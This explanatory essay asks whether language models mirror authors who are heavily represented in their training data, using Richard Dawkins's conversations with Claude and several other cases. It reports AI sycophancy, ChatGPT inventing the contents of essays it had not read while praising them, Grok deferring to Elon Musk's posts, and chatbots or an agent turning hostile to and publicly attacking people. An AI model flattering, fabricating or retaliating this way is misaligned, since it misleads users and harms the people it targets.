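# Why public figures with much writing in the training data may find language models uncannily agreeable

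## What the question is and what an answer would need

In the spring of 2026 the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for feedback on his unpublished novel. He found the answer "so subtle, so sensitive, so intelligent" that it moved him, as Olson reported in *AI’s Next Move Is Convincing Us Claude Has Feelings* (2026). Claude is a large language model, a program that learns to write from an enormous collection of text. Some people take up far more of that collection than others, and Dawkins is surely one of them, since he has written popular books for half a century and people argue about them widely online. The question is whether this leads a model to give such a person back some of their own style, framings and opinions, and whether they then feel understood when they are not.

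### What training leaves in a model

A language model begins with pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. The training program shows the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next would have had a higher probability. For a text of tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$ the model's penalty is

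$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

and pretraining pushes down the total of this penalty over the whole collection. Each token adds one term. A person with a million tokens in the collection therefore adds a thousand times as many terms as a person with a thousand, unless the developers remove duplicates or give some sources extra weight.

The result is a base model, which only continues text. It can finish a half-written essay, but it may follow a question with five more, because questions on the web often come in lists.

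Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes the usual stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Later stages optimize it for human or AI preferences, for instance by teaching it to prefer the better of two candidate answers. On an influential view, these stages add little knowledge and mainly teach the model what format and style to use. In support of this view, a few well-chosen examples or a suitable prompt can produce much of the finished assistant's behavior in a base model. If the view is right, a chatbot learns most of what it knows about a famous writer during pretraining, and post-training determines how much of that knowledge appears in its answers.

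The influence of an author's writing may not extend to a model's opinions. In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks whether a good essay for atheism would make future models more atheist. He expects it wouldn't, because companies consider religion too sensitive to leave to the training data and will train models to be neutral. This is a prediction without experimental evidence.

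An overrepresented author is a person whose own texts, quotations from them, or texts about them take up an unusually large share of the pretraining data. These three kinds of text give a model different information about the person. A blogger's archive contains whole arguments in the blogger's own voice, including the hedges and changes of mind. Quotations repeat a few sentences that other people picked, often to make their own point. A model could reproduce a politician's slogans word for word and still predict poorly what he would write in a private letter. A sprinter such as Usain Bolt appears in the data almost entirely in other people's words.

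What the training data says about a public figure can be hostile. Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, wrote about a strange encounter with Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot, and many outlets covered the story. For months afterward, readers sent him screenshots of chatbots that turned oddly hostile when his name came up, according to the excerpt of his later article on Longreads. Roose concluded that the systems had learned to associate his name with Sydney's demise. The computer scientist Mark Riedl told him that once a model memorizes a piece of web text, "it’s memorialized in the language model" (*How Do You Change a Chatbot’s Mind?*, The New York Times, 2024). Some chatbots also search the web as they answer, so screenshots alone can't show whether the hostility came from training or from a page the chatbot had just retrieved. Either way, a public figure who appears often in the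 training data won't necessarily find chatbots friendly.

### The hypothesis, link by link

The full hypothesis is a chain of five claims:

1. Some authors take up much more of the pretraining data than others.
2. The model retains more of those authors: more of their phrases, facts about them, and positions they hold.
3. The model recognizes them in conversation, by name or by style.
4. Its answers then move toward their style or their opinions.
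5. They feel understood.

Any of these can be true even if the next one is false. Evidence that models retain some authors better than others goes back several years. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) cites a 2023 finding that ChatGPT and GPT-4 knew more about popular novels by White American authors than about novels by Black American authors or English-language novels from the rest of the world. Those models are long out of date, and the finding concerns groups of books, so it is weak evidence of how much a current model retains of any one living writer.

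A model can easily recognize a user by name, since the user can give it. Recognition by style (informally, "truesight") is stranger. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper describes pasting 125 words of an unpublished column into Claude Opus 4.7 and getting her own name back as the likeliest author. The same model could not identify friends of hers who publish little under their real names, as the hypothesis predicts. But Mills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, argues that Piper is the leading representative of a style shared by a whole circle of writers, so the model may be naming the circle's best-known member. Piper's own tests fit this explanation rather well. When she pasted in a private chat message from one friend, Claude's wrong guesses included Piper.

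The step from answers to feelings fails for at least one prominent writer. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that when he asks models to write in his style, he hates the result, which "captures all the quirks I hate most". But he had asked for an imitation and could see it as one. The hypothesis is about a model that drifts toward its user without being asked, which the user may not notice.

### Other ways to get the same experience

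A famous person could feel understood by a chatbot for reasons unrelated to their place in the training data. The simplest is flattery that every user gets. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answer less accurate or candid. *ELEPHANT* (2025) found that in 48% of cases, models affirmed whichever side of a personal conflict the user presented. Post-training can strengthen this tendency. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a 2025 admission by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses. If flattery is the whole explanation, a first-time novelist with no public record should get as warm a reply as Dawkins did.

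Many chatbots also store notes from earlier conversations and give them to the model. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, found that two weeks of a person's own conversations often made models more sycophantic toward that person. A model can also seem to recognize someone when it is only drawing on stored text. One reader of Piper's article repeated her test and at first got other writers' names, then realized that most of them came from a list of writers in his saved preferences. He deleted the preferences and tried several more times, and the model named Piper every time. Piper had guarded against this from the start by using a private mode with memory off, then a friend's computer, then the model's programming interface.

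A subtler rival explanation is that the author shaped the field, so the model's ordinary answer already matches their view. Patrick McKenzie, who writes as patio11 and advises consumers on dealing with banks, regularly gets emails asking for help. He sometimes gives the facts in them to models, and he reports that the models are getting really good at "Patio11-As-A-Service" (quoted in *Don’t write for LLMs, just record everything*). Some academics now seek this kind of influence. The philosopher Craig Warmke says that influencing language models has been one motive for his and his coauthors' writing since about 2023, according to Daily Nous' *Influential Ideas in an AI Era* (2026).

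Suppose McKenzie asks such a model about a bank dispute. The answer will sound like him without the model recognizing him, and anyone else who asks will get a similar answer. This explanation is close to the hypothesis, because his large share of the training data may be part of why the default answer sounds like him, but it doesn't require recognition. The two can be told apart by asking the same question from a stranger's account, in a stranger's prose. If the answer is the same, McKenzie was getting the model's default.

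Another possible explanation is that the model has simply read the text well. A chatbot given a whole manuscript can point to the themes, the jokes and the slow middle chapters without drawing on anything it learned about the novelist in training. Mishra (2026), in *Look What You Made Me Do*, suggests that literary people in particular might make too much of this, because a model that has learned from every literary critic produces by default exactly the cues that they take as evidence of another mind. An answer would need to compare the model's response to the novelist's manuscript with its response to one of similar quality by an unknown writer.

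Published accounts are also selective. A columnist is more likely to write about a conversation with a chatbot if it was astonishing, and nobody knows how many prominent authors tried one and found it bland. To avoid this bias, a study must pick its authors before anyone knows who will be impressed.

Several of these can be at work in one conversation, which is why even a very vivid anecdote can't decide between them.

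### When the sense of being understood is false

Felt understanding is a person's impression that a reply reflects an understanding of what they think and mean. People can have this impression whether or not the model understands them, so calling it false requires a test that doesn't depend on how they feel. The impression is false if the model would affirm the opposite view as readily, or if the model cannot predict the person's judgment on a new question.

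Suppose a columnist, Anna, has argued against rent control for years. She pastes in a new draft, and the model replies that she has seen what everyone else misses. To run the opposite-view test, she writes 20 short drafts against rent control and 20 equally competent drafts for it, and submits each in a fresh chat as her own opinion. If the model endorses 18 of the drafts against and 17 of the drafts for, the ratio of the two rates is 0.90 to 0.85, or about 1.06. Someone who saw only the praise and had to guess which side it was praising would do barely better than chance, so the praise carries almost no information about Anna's view, however well it is worded. If the model had endorsed only 5 of the drafts for rent control, the ratio would be 3.6 and the praise would be informative.

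Even then, the result might have little to do with Anna, since the model's answers may oppose rent control whoever is asking. Repeating the test with a stranger's name and prose would show whether they do. The test also applies only to endorsement, so a model shouldn't be marked down for accurately restating the case on both sides.

For the new-question test, suppose a film critic named Tomas watches 20 films released after the model's training data end and, before publishing anything about them, writes down whether he would recommend each one. The model is given his name and a synopsis of each film, and it predicts 14 of his verdicts correctly. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 6 times in 100, so this looks like modest evidence that the model can predict his taste. But when the model predicts the verdicts of a typical critic at a similar newspaper, 13 of those predictions also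 match Tomas's verdicts. Nearly all of its success therefore came from predicting what a critic of his type would say. As Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten, many people share a writing style and a set of opinions while being different individuals. The informative films are the ones on which Tomas disagrees with his colleagues, and a serious version of the test would need many more than 20 films.

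The two tests can give different results. A model might predict Tomas's verdicts 19 times out of 20 and still praise whatever he submits. By the definition above, his sense of being understood would then be false despite the model's accuracy, because the praise that gave him that feeling did not depend on that accuracy.

### How far anyone has got

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have tested the whole chain or even set out all five links in one place, though a blog comment setting them out would be easy to miss.

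The pseudonymous essayist Gwern comes closest to stating this explanation in *writing online*. He urges people to write more on the public internet because, in return for a little writing, companies will compete to make their models "ever more like, and useful to, me". He connects the training data to the model's answers and treats the resemblance as a benefit. He doesn't discuss how authors react to those answers, or the possibility that they mistake the resemblance for understanding.

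*Don't write for LLMs, just record everything* replies that writing for LLMs is unlikely even to be useful. It argues that training on a person's work helps only if the model then uses what it learned there by default, and that anyone starting now is far behind in word count and in developing a distinctive voice. The essay rests, by its own account, on intuition and personal use, with little concrete evidence. A commenter on the essay uses the term "pretraining-famous" for people whom every assistant knows from its training.

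The closest thing to an experiment on this question tests whether models recognize a user by name and what effect that has. In a 2026 study on the blog of the research group Transluce, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models 280 user identities through Claude Code, a programming tool that shows the model the account's email address. A quarter of the identities were well-known AI researchers, a quarter were celebrities from other fields, a quarter were invented people at the same employers as the researchers, and the rest represented the general US population. The study included the invented people to separate the effect of the name from that of the workplace.

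Claude could recall specific achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous users when given their name and profession. With well-known AI people, it graded other assistants' answers slightly more harshly (by 0.11 points out of 10) and reported slightly less confidence in itself. The shifts for individuals were larger and went in different directions. On borderline requests, Claude showed 7.3 percentage points less suspicion than average toward Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and 14 points more toward Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of language models.

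So models can recognize a famous name and change their behavior because of it, which is a good part of what the hypothesis requires. The changes themselves support it less, because harsher grading and a less confident assistant don't look much like flattery. But none of the tasks of Zhong and colleagues asked Claude to respond to a user's own opinions or prose, and the famous users were only names in a file, so there was no real user who could feel understood.

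## What public figures have reported

Some people who felt that a chatbot understood them have described their conversations in essays and interviews. Dawkins has given the fullest account.

### Two days with Claudia

Dawkins (2026) published the first of two essays about Claude on the website UnHerd on May 2. The essay argues about whether machines are conscious, so it has only a few lines about the novel. He starts from the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge whether a machine can think by whether it can pass for human in a written conversation. Turing's first sample question asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge. Claude wrote one in a couple of seconds, then one in the Scots of Robert Burns, one in Gaelic, and several more in the styles of other poets, including the famously bad William McGonagall.

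After a day of conversation, Dawkins asked Claude what it is like to be Claude. Claude answered that it didn't know whether it had an inner life, cited the philosopher Thomas Nagel's essay about being a bat, and added that the conversation had felt "genuinely engaging". Dawkins also gave it the text of his novel, which it read in a few seconds. The discussion that followed led him to exclaim, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!"

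He named this Claude "Claudia", and they agreed that it would die when he deleted the chat. He joked about a party where several Claudes compare their humans and the unluckiest one has Donald Trump, which Claudia called "absolutely delightful". When he asked whether it experiences "before" as earlier than "after", Claudia called that "possibly the most precisely formulated question anyone has ever asked" about its existence, and said it apprehends time the way a map apprehends space. When he suggested that consciousness evolved by degrees and that Claudia might be an intermediate stage, it replied that his prediction "feels right to me". After nearly two days, he felt he had gained a friend. He writes that when he suspects Claudia isn't conscious, he keeps quiet to spare her feelings.

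Dawkins's essay doesn't quote what Claude said about the novel. The science writer James Gleick notes the omission in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* and supposes that the response "must have been fulsome". That's a fair guess, but Dawkins could have been reacting to a perceptive remark about a minor character or to several paragraphs of praise, and the two would need quite different explanations.

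### What his published work could have added

The novel was unpublished and unfinished, so Claude could not have memorized it or any review of it. This rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which a model repeats an author's own book back to him.

His published work could also have helped less directly. Dawkins has written about consciousness for half a century. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976) he called it "the most profound mystery facing modern biology" and speculated that it might arise once a brain's model of the world includes a model of itself, adding that computers might become conscious too. The book has been famous for so long that its arguments must have appeared many times in the training data, if only in other people's summaries. So when Dawkins asked Claudia about the evolution of consciousness, his line of thought was unusually easy for the model to predict and continue.

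The same could be true of the novel. Suppose one of its characters calls a religion a virus of the mind, a comparison Dawkins made in a well-known essay in the early 1990s. A model that has learned the comparison could connect the passage to the argument behind it and raise an objection that Dawkins has spent years answering. He might find this astonishingly perceptive. But the model would probably do the same if a stranger had written the passage, because the idea itself triggers the connection.

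Dawkins doesn't report whether Claude had identified him. In letters he published three days later, two Claudes call him "Richard", so they had at least his first name. The rest would not have been hard to work out. A Claude model recognized Piper from a short passage, and a novel provides much more text, though a writer known for nonfiction may be harder to recognize in fiction. His name may also have been on the first page of the file. None of Claudia's remarks in the first essay mention his books or reputation. This is weak evidence that it hadn't recognized him, because he chose which remarks to include.

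### Whether Claude ever disagreed

Claudia contradicts Dawkins on little in the first essay except its main subject, which is whether Claude is conscious. Dawkins was inclined to believe that it is, and Claudia would not confirm it.

In the second essay, UnHerd's *When Claudia met Claudius* (2026), Dawkins started a fresh chat, named it Claudius, and had it exchange letters with Claudia while he served as "passive postman". Claudius too wrote that it did not know whether it was conscious, or whether the affection with which it signed its letters was real, according to ThePrint's *Biologist Richard Dawkins experiments with Anthropic’s Claude, says AI can be conscious* (2026). A chatbot that always told Dawkins what he wanted to hear would have said that it was conscious. But this restraint may have had nothing to do with him, because a company can train a model to express uncertainty about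 its own consciousness to everyone.

The models conceded more on politics. Dawkins asked each of them two questions about Trump, one of which was apparently whether Trump is the best president ever. Claudia answered that the two questions were not symmetrical, because no serious scholarly measure supports "best ever". Claudius became similarly candid after hearing Claudia's answer, and concluded that "the mothership instills the caution" and "the conversation erodes it".

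These questions come closest in either essay to an opposite-view test, and Claude did not affirm both sides. But Dawkins had already shown his opinion of Trump by making him the punchline of his joke. A model following its user would have dropped its caution in this direction, and so would a model reporting the consensus of historians. An admirer of Trump could help distinguish these explanations by spending three friendly days with Claude and then asking the same two questions. If Claude still refused to defend "best ever", that would be evidence against simple agreement with the user.

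The letters also contain a good deal of praise for Dawkins, who delivered them. In *The Situation With Richard Dawkins’ AI Girlfriend Just Got Way Weirder*, Frank Landymore highlights Claudius's explanation for Claudia's insights, "Three days with Richard will do that", and its remark that Richard "teaches by noticing". Both models had the information that Dawkins would read every letter. Claudia wrote to Claudius, "We are both shaped by him, but differently". This is true in a limited sense, since everything he typed stayed in the chat and influenced each later reply, but an unknown person who typed for two days would shape a chat just as much.

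### What his critics blamed

Many readers thought flattery explained the whole affair. The blogger Coagulopath lists Claudia's compliments and asks whether a man as celebrated as Dawkins had really never met a human who behaved like this. The neurologist Steven Novella, in *Richard Dawkins Discovers AI and Philosophy* (2026), blames "typical AI sycophancy", which he says experienced users recognize at once. He also objects that Dawkins asked deep philosophical questions, which Novella considers the easiest kind for a chatbot because a reply can sound profound without being tested. Novella thinks Dawkins was looking for evidence to support his own idea without realizing it.

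In *Richard Dawkins and The Claude Delusion*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus blames mimicry and doesn't mention flattery. He argues that Claude produces the kind of thing people write about their inner lives, and that Dawkins never asked how it came to produce it.

The difference between these two diagnoses matters for overrepresented authors. A model that flatters its users would praise an unknown novelist just as readily. If mimicry explains the conversation, the reply depends on the training data, which contains far more writing by and about Dawkins than about nearly anyone else. Marcus's explanation therefore leaves room for the hypothesis, although he was arguing about something else. None of these critics gave Claude an unknown writer's novel and counted the compliments for comparison. They diagnosed sycophancy from the tone of the quoted lines. That tone suggests sycophancy, but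 Dawkins may also have asked some questions that deserved praise.

Mishra, who says that Dawkins shaped how he thinks, warns that if a chatbot can charm so celebrated a skeptic, "the gates were never going to hold for the rest of us". The hypothesis suggests that this inference may be backwards. A skeptic whose arguments appear throughout the training data might be easier to charm than an unknown one, because the model has been trained so much on continuing those arguments.

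The biologist Jerry Coyne, a friend of Dawkins who disagrees with him about Claude, describes a small experiment on his blog, in Why Evolution Is True's *Dawkins* (2026). He asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, for a Shakespearean sonnet mocking people who think sex is a spectrum. His request set the poem's position but didn't mention eggs or sperm. Even so, the poem rests its case on "Small sperm, large egg", the definition of sex that Coyne defends in public. He might well feel that Grok knew his mind, but this is the standard argument for that position and other biologists make it too, so Grok could have produced it for anyone who made the same request. Coyne thought the poem was excellent, but it didn't make him more inclined to think Grok is conscious.

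Dawkins had become less sure of himself by November 2026. "I perhaps foolishly stuck my neck out," he told Peter Hoskin in *Dawkins’s leap of faith*, a profile in the magazine Prospect. He granted that the machines mostly deny being conscious and that they are products of human design, whereas people evolved. He still challenged skeptics who accept that some future machine might be conscious to name something it could do that would convince them and that Claude doesn't already do. His doubts about consciousness don't affect his judgment of Claude as a reader of fiction, because a program with no inner life could still make acute remarks about a plot.

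### Praise for unread essays, and a way around praise

A chatbot can praise a piece of writing without having read it, as the American writer Amanda Guinzburg found in 2025. She gave ChatGPT links to some of her essays and asked it to help her choose which to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT praised the essays warmly and gave reasons for its praise, but got the details wrong. When she pressed it, it replied that it had not read them and apologized, then did the same thing with the next essay. She published screenshots of the conversation that June under the title *Diabolus Ex Machina*.

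ChatGPT had not read the essays it praised, so skilled reading can't explain the praise. It probably wasn't drawing on memorized copies either, since it got the essays' contents wrong. The remaining explanation is flattery, combined with invented details that looked like close attention. Guinzburg was also far less present in the training data than Dawkins, so her case suggests that a writer can receive lavish and apparently specific praise without such a presence. The comparison is limited, however, because Dawkins used another company's model, Claude, a year later and pasted in the text itself. He then discussed the book with Claude and would presumably have noticed if it had made up chapters.

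While writing *Searches* (2025), a book about what technology companies do to people's sense of self, the journalist Vauhini Vara gave chapters to ChatGPT and printed its replies between them. Its replies were complimentary throughout, but they also encouraged her to treat the technology industry and its leaders more favorably, which ran against much of her argument. So a model can flatter an author while making suggestions that conflict with the author's opinions. Anyone testing the hypothesis would have to score tone and opinion separately, or Vara's exchange would look like agreement.

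Yoshua Bengio is one of the most cited scientists alive and is overrepresented in the machine learning literature. On the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in December 2025, he said that chatbots had been useless for evaluating his research ideas because their feedback was always positive. He began to lie to them, presenting his ideas as a colleague's, and the answers became more critical and more useful.

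Bengio's trick is the closest any of these reports comes to an experiment, because he changed only whose idea he said it was, and the reply changed. This is good evidence of ordinary flattery of the user, but the same trick should work for a graduate student, so it doesn't show whether his fame made the flattery worse. To test that, he would have had to present the idea as his own twice, once as Yoshua Bengio and once as somebody absent from the model's training data.

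### Authors who disliked the copy

Other authors have been repelled by a model's version of them. Most of the well-known examples date from 2023, so they involve models that are now several generations old.

Douglas Hofstadter wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a well-known book about minds, mathematics and self-reference. In 2023 a reader asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to explain in Hofstadter's voice why he had written it, and sent him the result. Hofstadter criticized the essay in The Atlantic that July, finding it generic, inflated and nothing like his own writing. It discussed big themes where he would have told an anecdote, and he compared it with the real story, which begins with him coming across a small book about Gödel's proof as a teenager.

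GPT-4's poor imitation of Hofstadter counts against the idea that a large share of the training data is enough for a model to imitate an author well. His book sold very widely, people have discussed it online since the internet's early days, and he described its origins in the preface to a later edition. Either GPT-4 had not retained that account well, or it had and the request failed to bring it out. We can't tell which from a single essay. Post-training is one possible cause, since it teaches a model a house style that may override an author's own. Philosophers showed that a better imitation of an author was possible even then when they built a model specially on Daniel Dennett's work.

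The songwriter Nick Cave reacted even more strongly in January 2023, when a fan sent him lyrics that ChatGPT had written in his style. He called the song "a grotesque mockery of what it is to be human". He objected partly on the grounds that songs come out of suffering and a program doesn't suffer. Better lyrics wouldn't answer that objection, so complaints like his are weak evidence of how accurate the copy was.

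All of these authors knew they were reading an imitation, and people asked to judge an imitation of themselves tend to look for faults. Dawkins, by contrast, was reading a reply to him about his own book, and had no reason to compare its sentences with his. The same author could find a model's parody of him crude and its conversation uncannily sympathetic, even if both draw on the same knowledge.

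### Agreement and hostility from a search

A chatbot can also look up a public figure's opinions while it is answering. In July 2025, soon after xAI released Grok 4, a user asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The steps displayed with the answer showed that Grok had searched the social network X for Elon Musk's posts on the subject. Simon Willison tried the same question and saw Grok run a similar search before answering "Israel". He found no instruction to consult Musk in the text that xAI gives the model before each conversation. His best guess was that Grok had inferred that Musk's opinion was relevant because Musk owned xAI, the company that built it. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later and changed Grok's instructions.

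If Musk had asked Grok the question himself, it would have searched for his opinion and repeated it to him. It would not have needed to recognize him, since it did the same when Willison asked. Pretraining may have taught the model who Musk was, but the opinion came from the search. If Grok had not displayed its searches, the answer would have looked like a conviction the model had picked up in training, and only a test with web access turned off could have shown otherwise.

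Search can make a chatbot hostile in the same way. The German student Marvin von Hagen had an experience similar to Kevin Roose's at around the same time. He had published the confidential rules of Microsoft's Sydney chatbot, and in February 2023 he asked it what it thought of him. It looked him up, found his posts about the rules, and told him that he was a threat to its security and privacy. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular programming library, reported that he had turned down a code contribution from an AI agent, a program that acts on its own over many steps. The agent then went through his record as a contributor and published a post accusing him of prejudice.

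Neither man was a celebrity, but a few pages on the web were enough for a model to recognize him. Their cases show that models don't always flatter people they recognize, and that recognition can turn a model against a person. They can't show that accounting for a large share of the training data has this effect. Shambaugh also couldn't see what instructions the agent's owner had given it.

### What case reports leave out

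Fame affects which conversations the public hears about. Suppose that one user in fifty has a conversation that feels uncanny, whether or not the user is famous. Then 20 of 1,000 well-known authors will have such a conversation, as will 200,000 of 10 million other users. Editors will print an essay by any of the 20, but almost none of the 200,000 will find a publisher. Someone who read only the printed essays might reasonably suspect that fame makes these conversations more likely, although in this example it has no effect. The hypothesis is about the rates in the two groups, which a handful of essays can't reveal. Editors also print disappointed reactions from well-known authors such as Hofstadter and Cave, so the selection favors strong reactions in both directions.

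The reports also lack a comparison user. Dawkins talked to two instances of Claude, but he was the only user. A useful comparison would have been a retired biology teacher of about his age, with an unpublished novel and an interest in consciousness, who spent the same two days with the same model. If the teacher had also come to see the model as a friend, Dawkins's writing in the training data would explain little of his reaction. One teacher wouldn't settle the question, since people differ in how readily they warm to a chatbot, but would have been more informative than another public figure's essay.

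Finally, authors publish only parts of their conversations. Dawkins calls his quotations a small sample. The biologist PZ Myers, in Pharyngula's *Oh god…Dawkins said what now?* (2026), reproduces a passage missing from a version of the essay on UnHerd's site. Dawkins couldn't sleep and told Claudia that he had restless legs. Claudia replied, "I am glad", and then explained that it was glad he had come back. Dawkins told it that this was, in one way, the most human thing it had said.

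Excerpts also leave out the conditions of a chat. Dawkins doesn't say whether Claude had stored notes about him from earlier chats, whether it could search the web, or what he typed before giving it the novel. The full record of the chat, which still existed when he wrote his second essay, would show what he typed, what Claude said about the book, and whether it ever used his surname.

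## Why predicting text involves modeling its author

A model can lower its pretraining loss by inferring who is writing. Suppose a newspaper column spends three paragraphs on traffic and then continues, "The real problem on our roads is". A cycling campaigner and a taxi driver would finish that sentence differently. A model that can infer from the first three paragraphs which of them is writing will assign more probability to the words that actually follow, even if the column is unsigned.

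Let $t$ be the text so far, $w$ the next word and $a$ a possible author. Then

$$P(w \mid t) = \sum_a P(w \mid a, t)\,P(a \mid t).$$

The first factor is the probability that author $a$ would write $w$ next. The second is the probability that $a$ wrote the text so far. Every possible author contributes to the prediction, and an author contributes more if the text so far looks like their work. The equation is ordinary probability theory, but it is an empirical question whether a language model computes anything like it.

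*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula, but its $a$ is a hidden state of the writer that includes emotions, beliefs and goals. So an "author" in the sum can be a named person or a type, such as an annoyed customer. Recognizing the type can make a model's predictions much better even if it never identifies the person.

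### Evidence that models infer authors

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements, each by a single author, and trained a small network to predict them without telling it there were different types of author. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, it produced that type's statements 89% of the time. So the network had inferred the type of author, and the inference affected what it wrote next.

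This was a toy world with three kinds of author, and Andreas grants that real models infer much less cleanly. There is good evidence that knowing the author helps predict real authors' writing. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch, each on about 643,000 tokens by one of eight novelists, among them Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. They then tested every model on books left out of the training. In all ten repetitions, the model trained on an author predicted that author's book best. Even when the researchers masked everything except common words such as "the" and "of", the models reliably learned the habits of five of the eight authors, so part of an author's signature has little to do with subject matter.

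Each of these models was trained on one author's writing, so it did not have to infer who wrote a passage, whereas a chatbot trained on the writing of millions of authors does.

### How fame affects the guess

By Bayes' rule, the probability that $a$ wrote the text is proportional to

$$P(a)\,P(t \mid a),$$

where $P(a)$ is the prior, meaning how likely this author was before the model read anything. An author who wrote a large share of the training data starts with a large prior.

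Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A model is reading an anonymous essay. Its prior is 5% for a famous essayist and 0.005% for an obscure writer, who is the true author. The essayist therefore starts ahead by a factor of 1,000. On average, each word favors the obscure writer by 0.05 nats, which means that the word is about 5% more probable if he wrote it. (A nat is a unit of evidence based on the natural logarithm.) After $n$ words, the odds in favor of the essayist are

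$$1000 \times e^{-0.05n}.$$

The two writers are equally likely when $0.05n = \ln 1000 \approx 6.91$, which takes about 138 words. After 50 words, the model's odds still favor the essayist by 82 to 1, although the evidence has favored the obscure writer from the start. After 200 words, the odds favor the obscure writer by 22 to 1.

If the two write alike, each word gives the model less evidence about which of them is writing. At 0.02 nats per word, reaching even odds takes about 345 words. Some pairs of real authors are also more alike than others. Stropkay and colleagues found that the models of L. Frank Baum and Ruth Plumly Thompson, who both wrote *Oz* books, predicted each other's work relatively well, while the models of Thompson and Austen predicted each other's work badly.

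As a result, a model favors famous names when guessing who wrote a short text by an unknown writer, so its wrong guesses should often be famous people. The same prior helps when the essayist really is the author. If each word favors him by 0.05 nats over everyone else combined, his probability passes 50% after about 59 words, compared with about 198 for the obscure writer.

The calculation treats each word as independent evidence, which overstates the total evidence. A writer discussing mortgages may use "lender" twelve times, and the twelfth use adds almost no information about who he is. The calculation also assumes that the model has learned the obscure writer's style. If the training data contained only three of his blog posts, the model may not have learned it, and then it will name the most similar author it knows instead, however much text it is given. This is essentially what Mills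 suspects happened when Claude named Piper.

A famous essayist may account for a noticeable share of the published essays on some subject, but he is only one of the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots. A model that uses the same prior over authors in conversation as it does for published text will greatly overestimate the probability that he is the user.

Research on identifying authors suggests that the break-even figures above are optimistic for most methods. The survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* cites a 2015 study by Eder that put the minimum for reliable attribution at about 5,000 words for novels in English and three other languages. At 1,000 words, more than 60% of the attributions were false. The survey also cites work by Luyckx and Daelemans in which accuracy fell from about 80% with two candidate authors to about 11% with 145. Newer methods still depend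 heavily on length. In *AuthBench* (2026), a benchmark for matching texts by the same author, the best score for finding a match within the top five results was 19% on short documents and 54% on the longest.

It is therefore surprising that Claude identified Piper from 125 words. A large language model may extract more information from each word than these methods do. Piper may also have had a high prior probability of being the author, like the essayist in the example, which would reduce the evidence needed from the text.

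### Continuing an author and answering one

When a model continues a text as its author, it should mirror the author if it recognizes them. If it recognizes Piper from half a column and has to write the other half, its best prediction uses her phrases and reaches a conclusion she would reach. This extends to opinions that the text hasn't mentioned yet. In Andreas's example, a writer asserts that rutabagas are sentient, and a model has to predict what else such a person believes to continue the text plausibly.

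A chatbot normally does something different, because it writes the reply. Let $m$ be the user's message, $u$ the person who wrote it and $r$ the person answering. The prediction is now

$$P(\text{reply} \mid m) = \sum_u \sum_r P(\text{reply} \mid r, u, m)\,P(r \mid u, m)\,P(u \mid m).$$

Recognizing the user narrows down $u$. The effect on the reply depends on the other two factors, which are who tends to answer this person and what they say. Dawkins gets questions from interviewers, thanks from readers who lost their faith, and angry letters from people who kept theirs. A model that had learned only to predict the text that follows his could produce any of these. For a writer with many enemies, recognition might well make an attack the most likely reply.

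If the model recognizes Anna, the columnist who opposes rent control, and she asks it to finish a new column from the first half, it should produce something close to her own conclusion. If she instead asks whether the column is right, the training data might suggest a reply from a grateful landlord or a furious tenants' organizer. The hypothesis that models reflect famous authors back at themselves follows quite directly for the first request, but for the second it needs a further reason why the person answering would agree with her.

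The two tasks do overlap. *You've never talked to a language model* (2023) points out that a model in effect predicts both sides of a conversation, although the chat software only lets it write one. The essay compares this to a chess engine, which will keep playing if someone turns the board around. The model can therefore draw on what it has worked out about how Anna would continue while it writes the reply to her, and some of that might show up in the reply. People also pick up each other's words in conversation, so a model trained on their conversations should learn to do the same. But it would then mirror an unknown user to some extent too.

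Many ordinary requests combine continuing a text with answering a user. When an author asks a chatbot to rewrite a paragraph or suggest an ending, its answer is also a continuation of the author's work. As far as his essay shows, Dawkins mostly discussed his novel with Claude rather than asking it to continue the book, so a resemblance between Claude's views and his would need more explanation than a resemblance in a chapter Claude had drafted for him.

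### Which character answers

If a reply depends on who is answering, a chatbot's reply depends on which character the model is playing. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a base model as able to play a vast range of characters. They credit the idea that a model is a simulator to the pseudonymous writer Janus, who proposed it in 2022.

Shanahan and colleagues compare the way a chatbot plays a character to a game of 20 questions. A person asks the chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it. The chatbot never settles on one. It only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier answers, so if the player has it generate the final reveal again, it may name a different object. They argue that the chatbot doesn't commit to a single character either. The conversation gradually narrows the range of possible characters, and a user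 can move the chatbot into a new role "deliberately or unwittingly".

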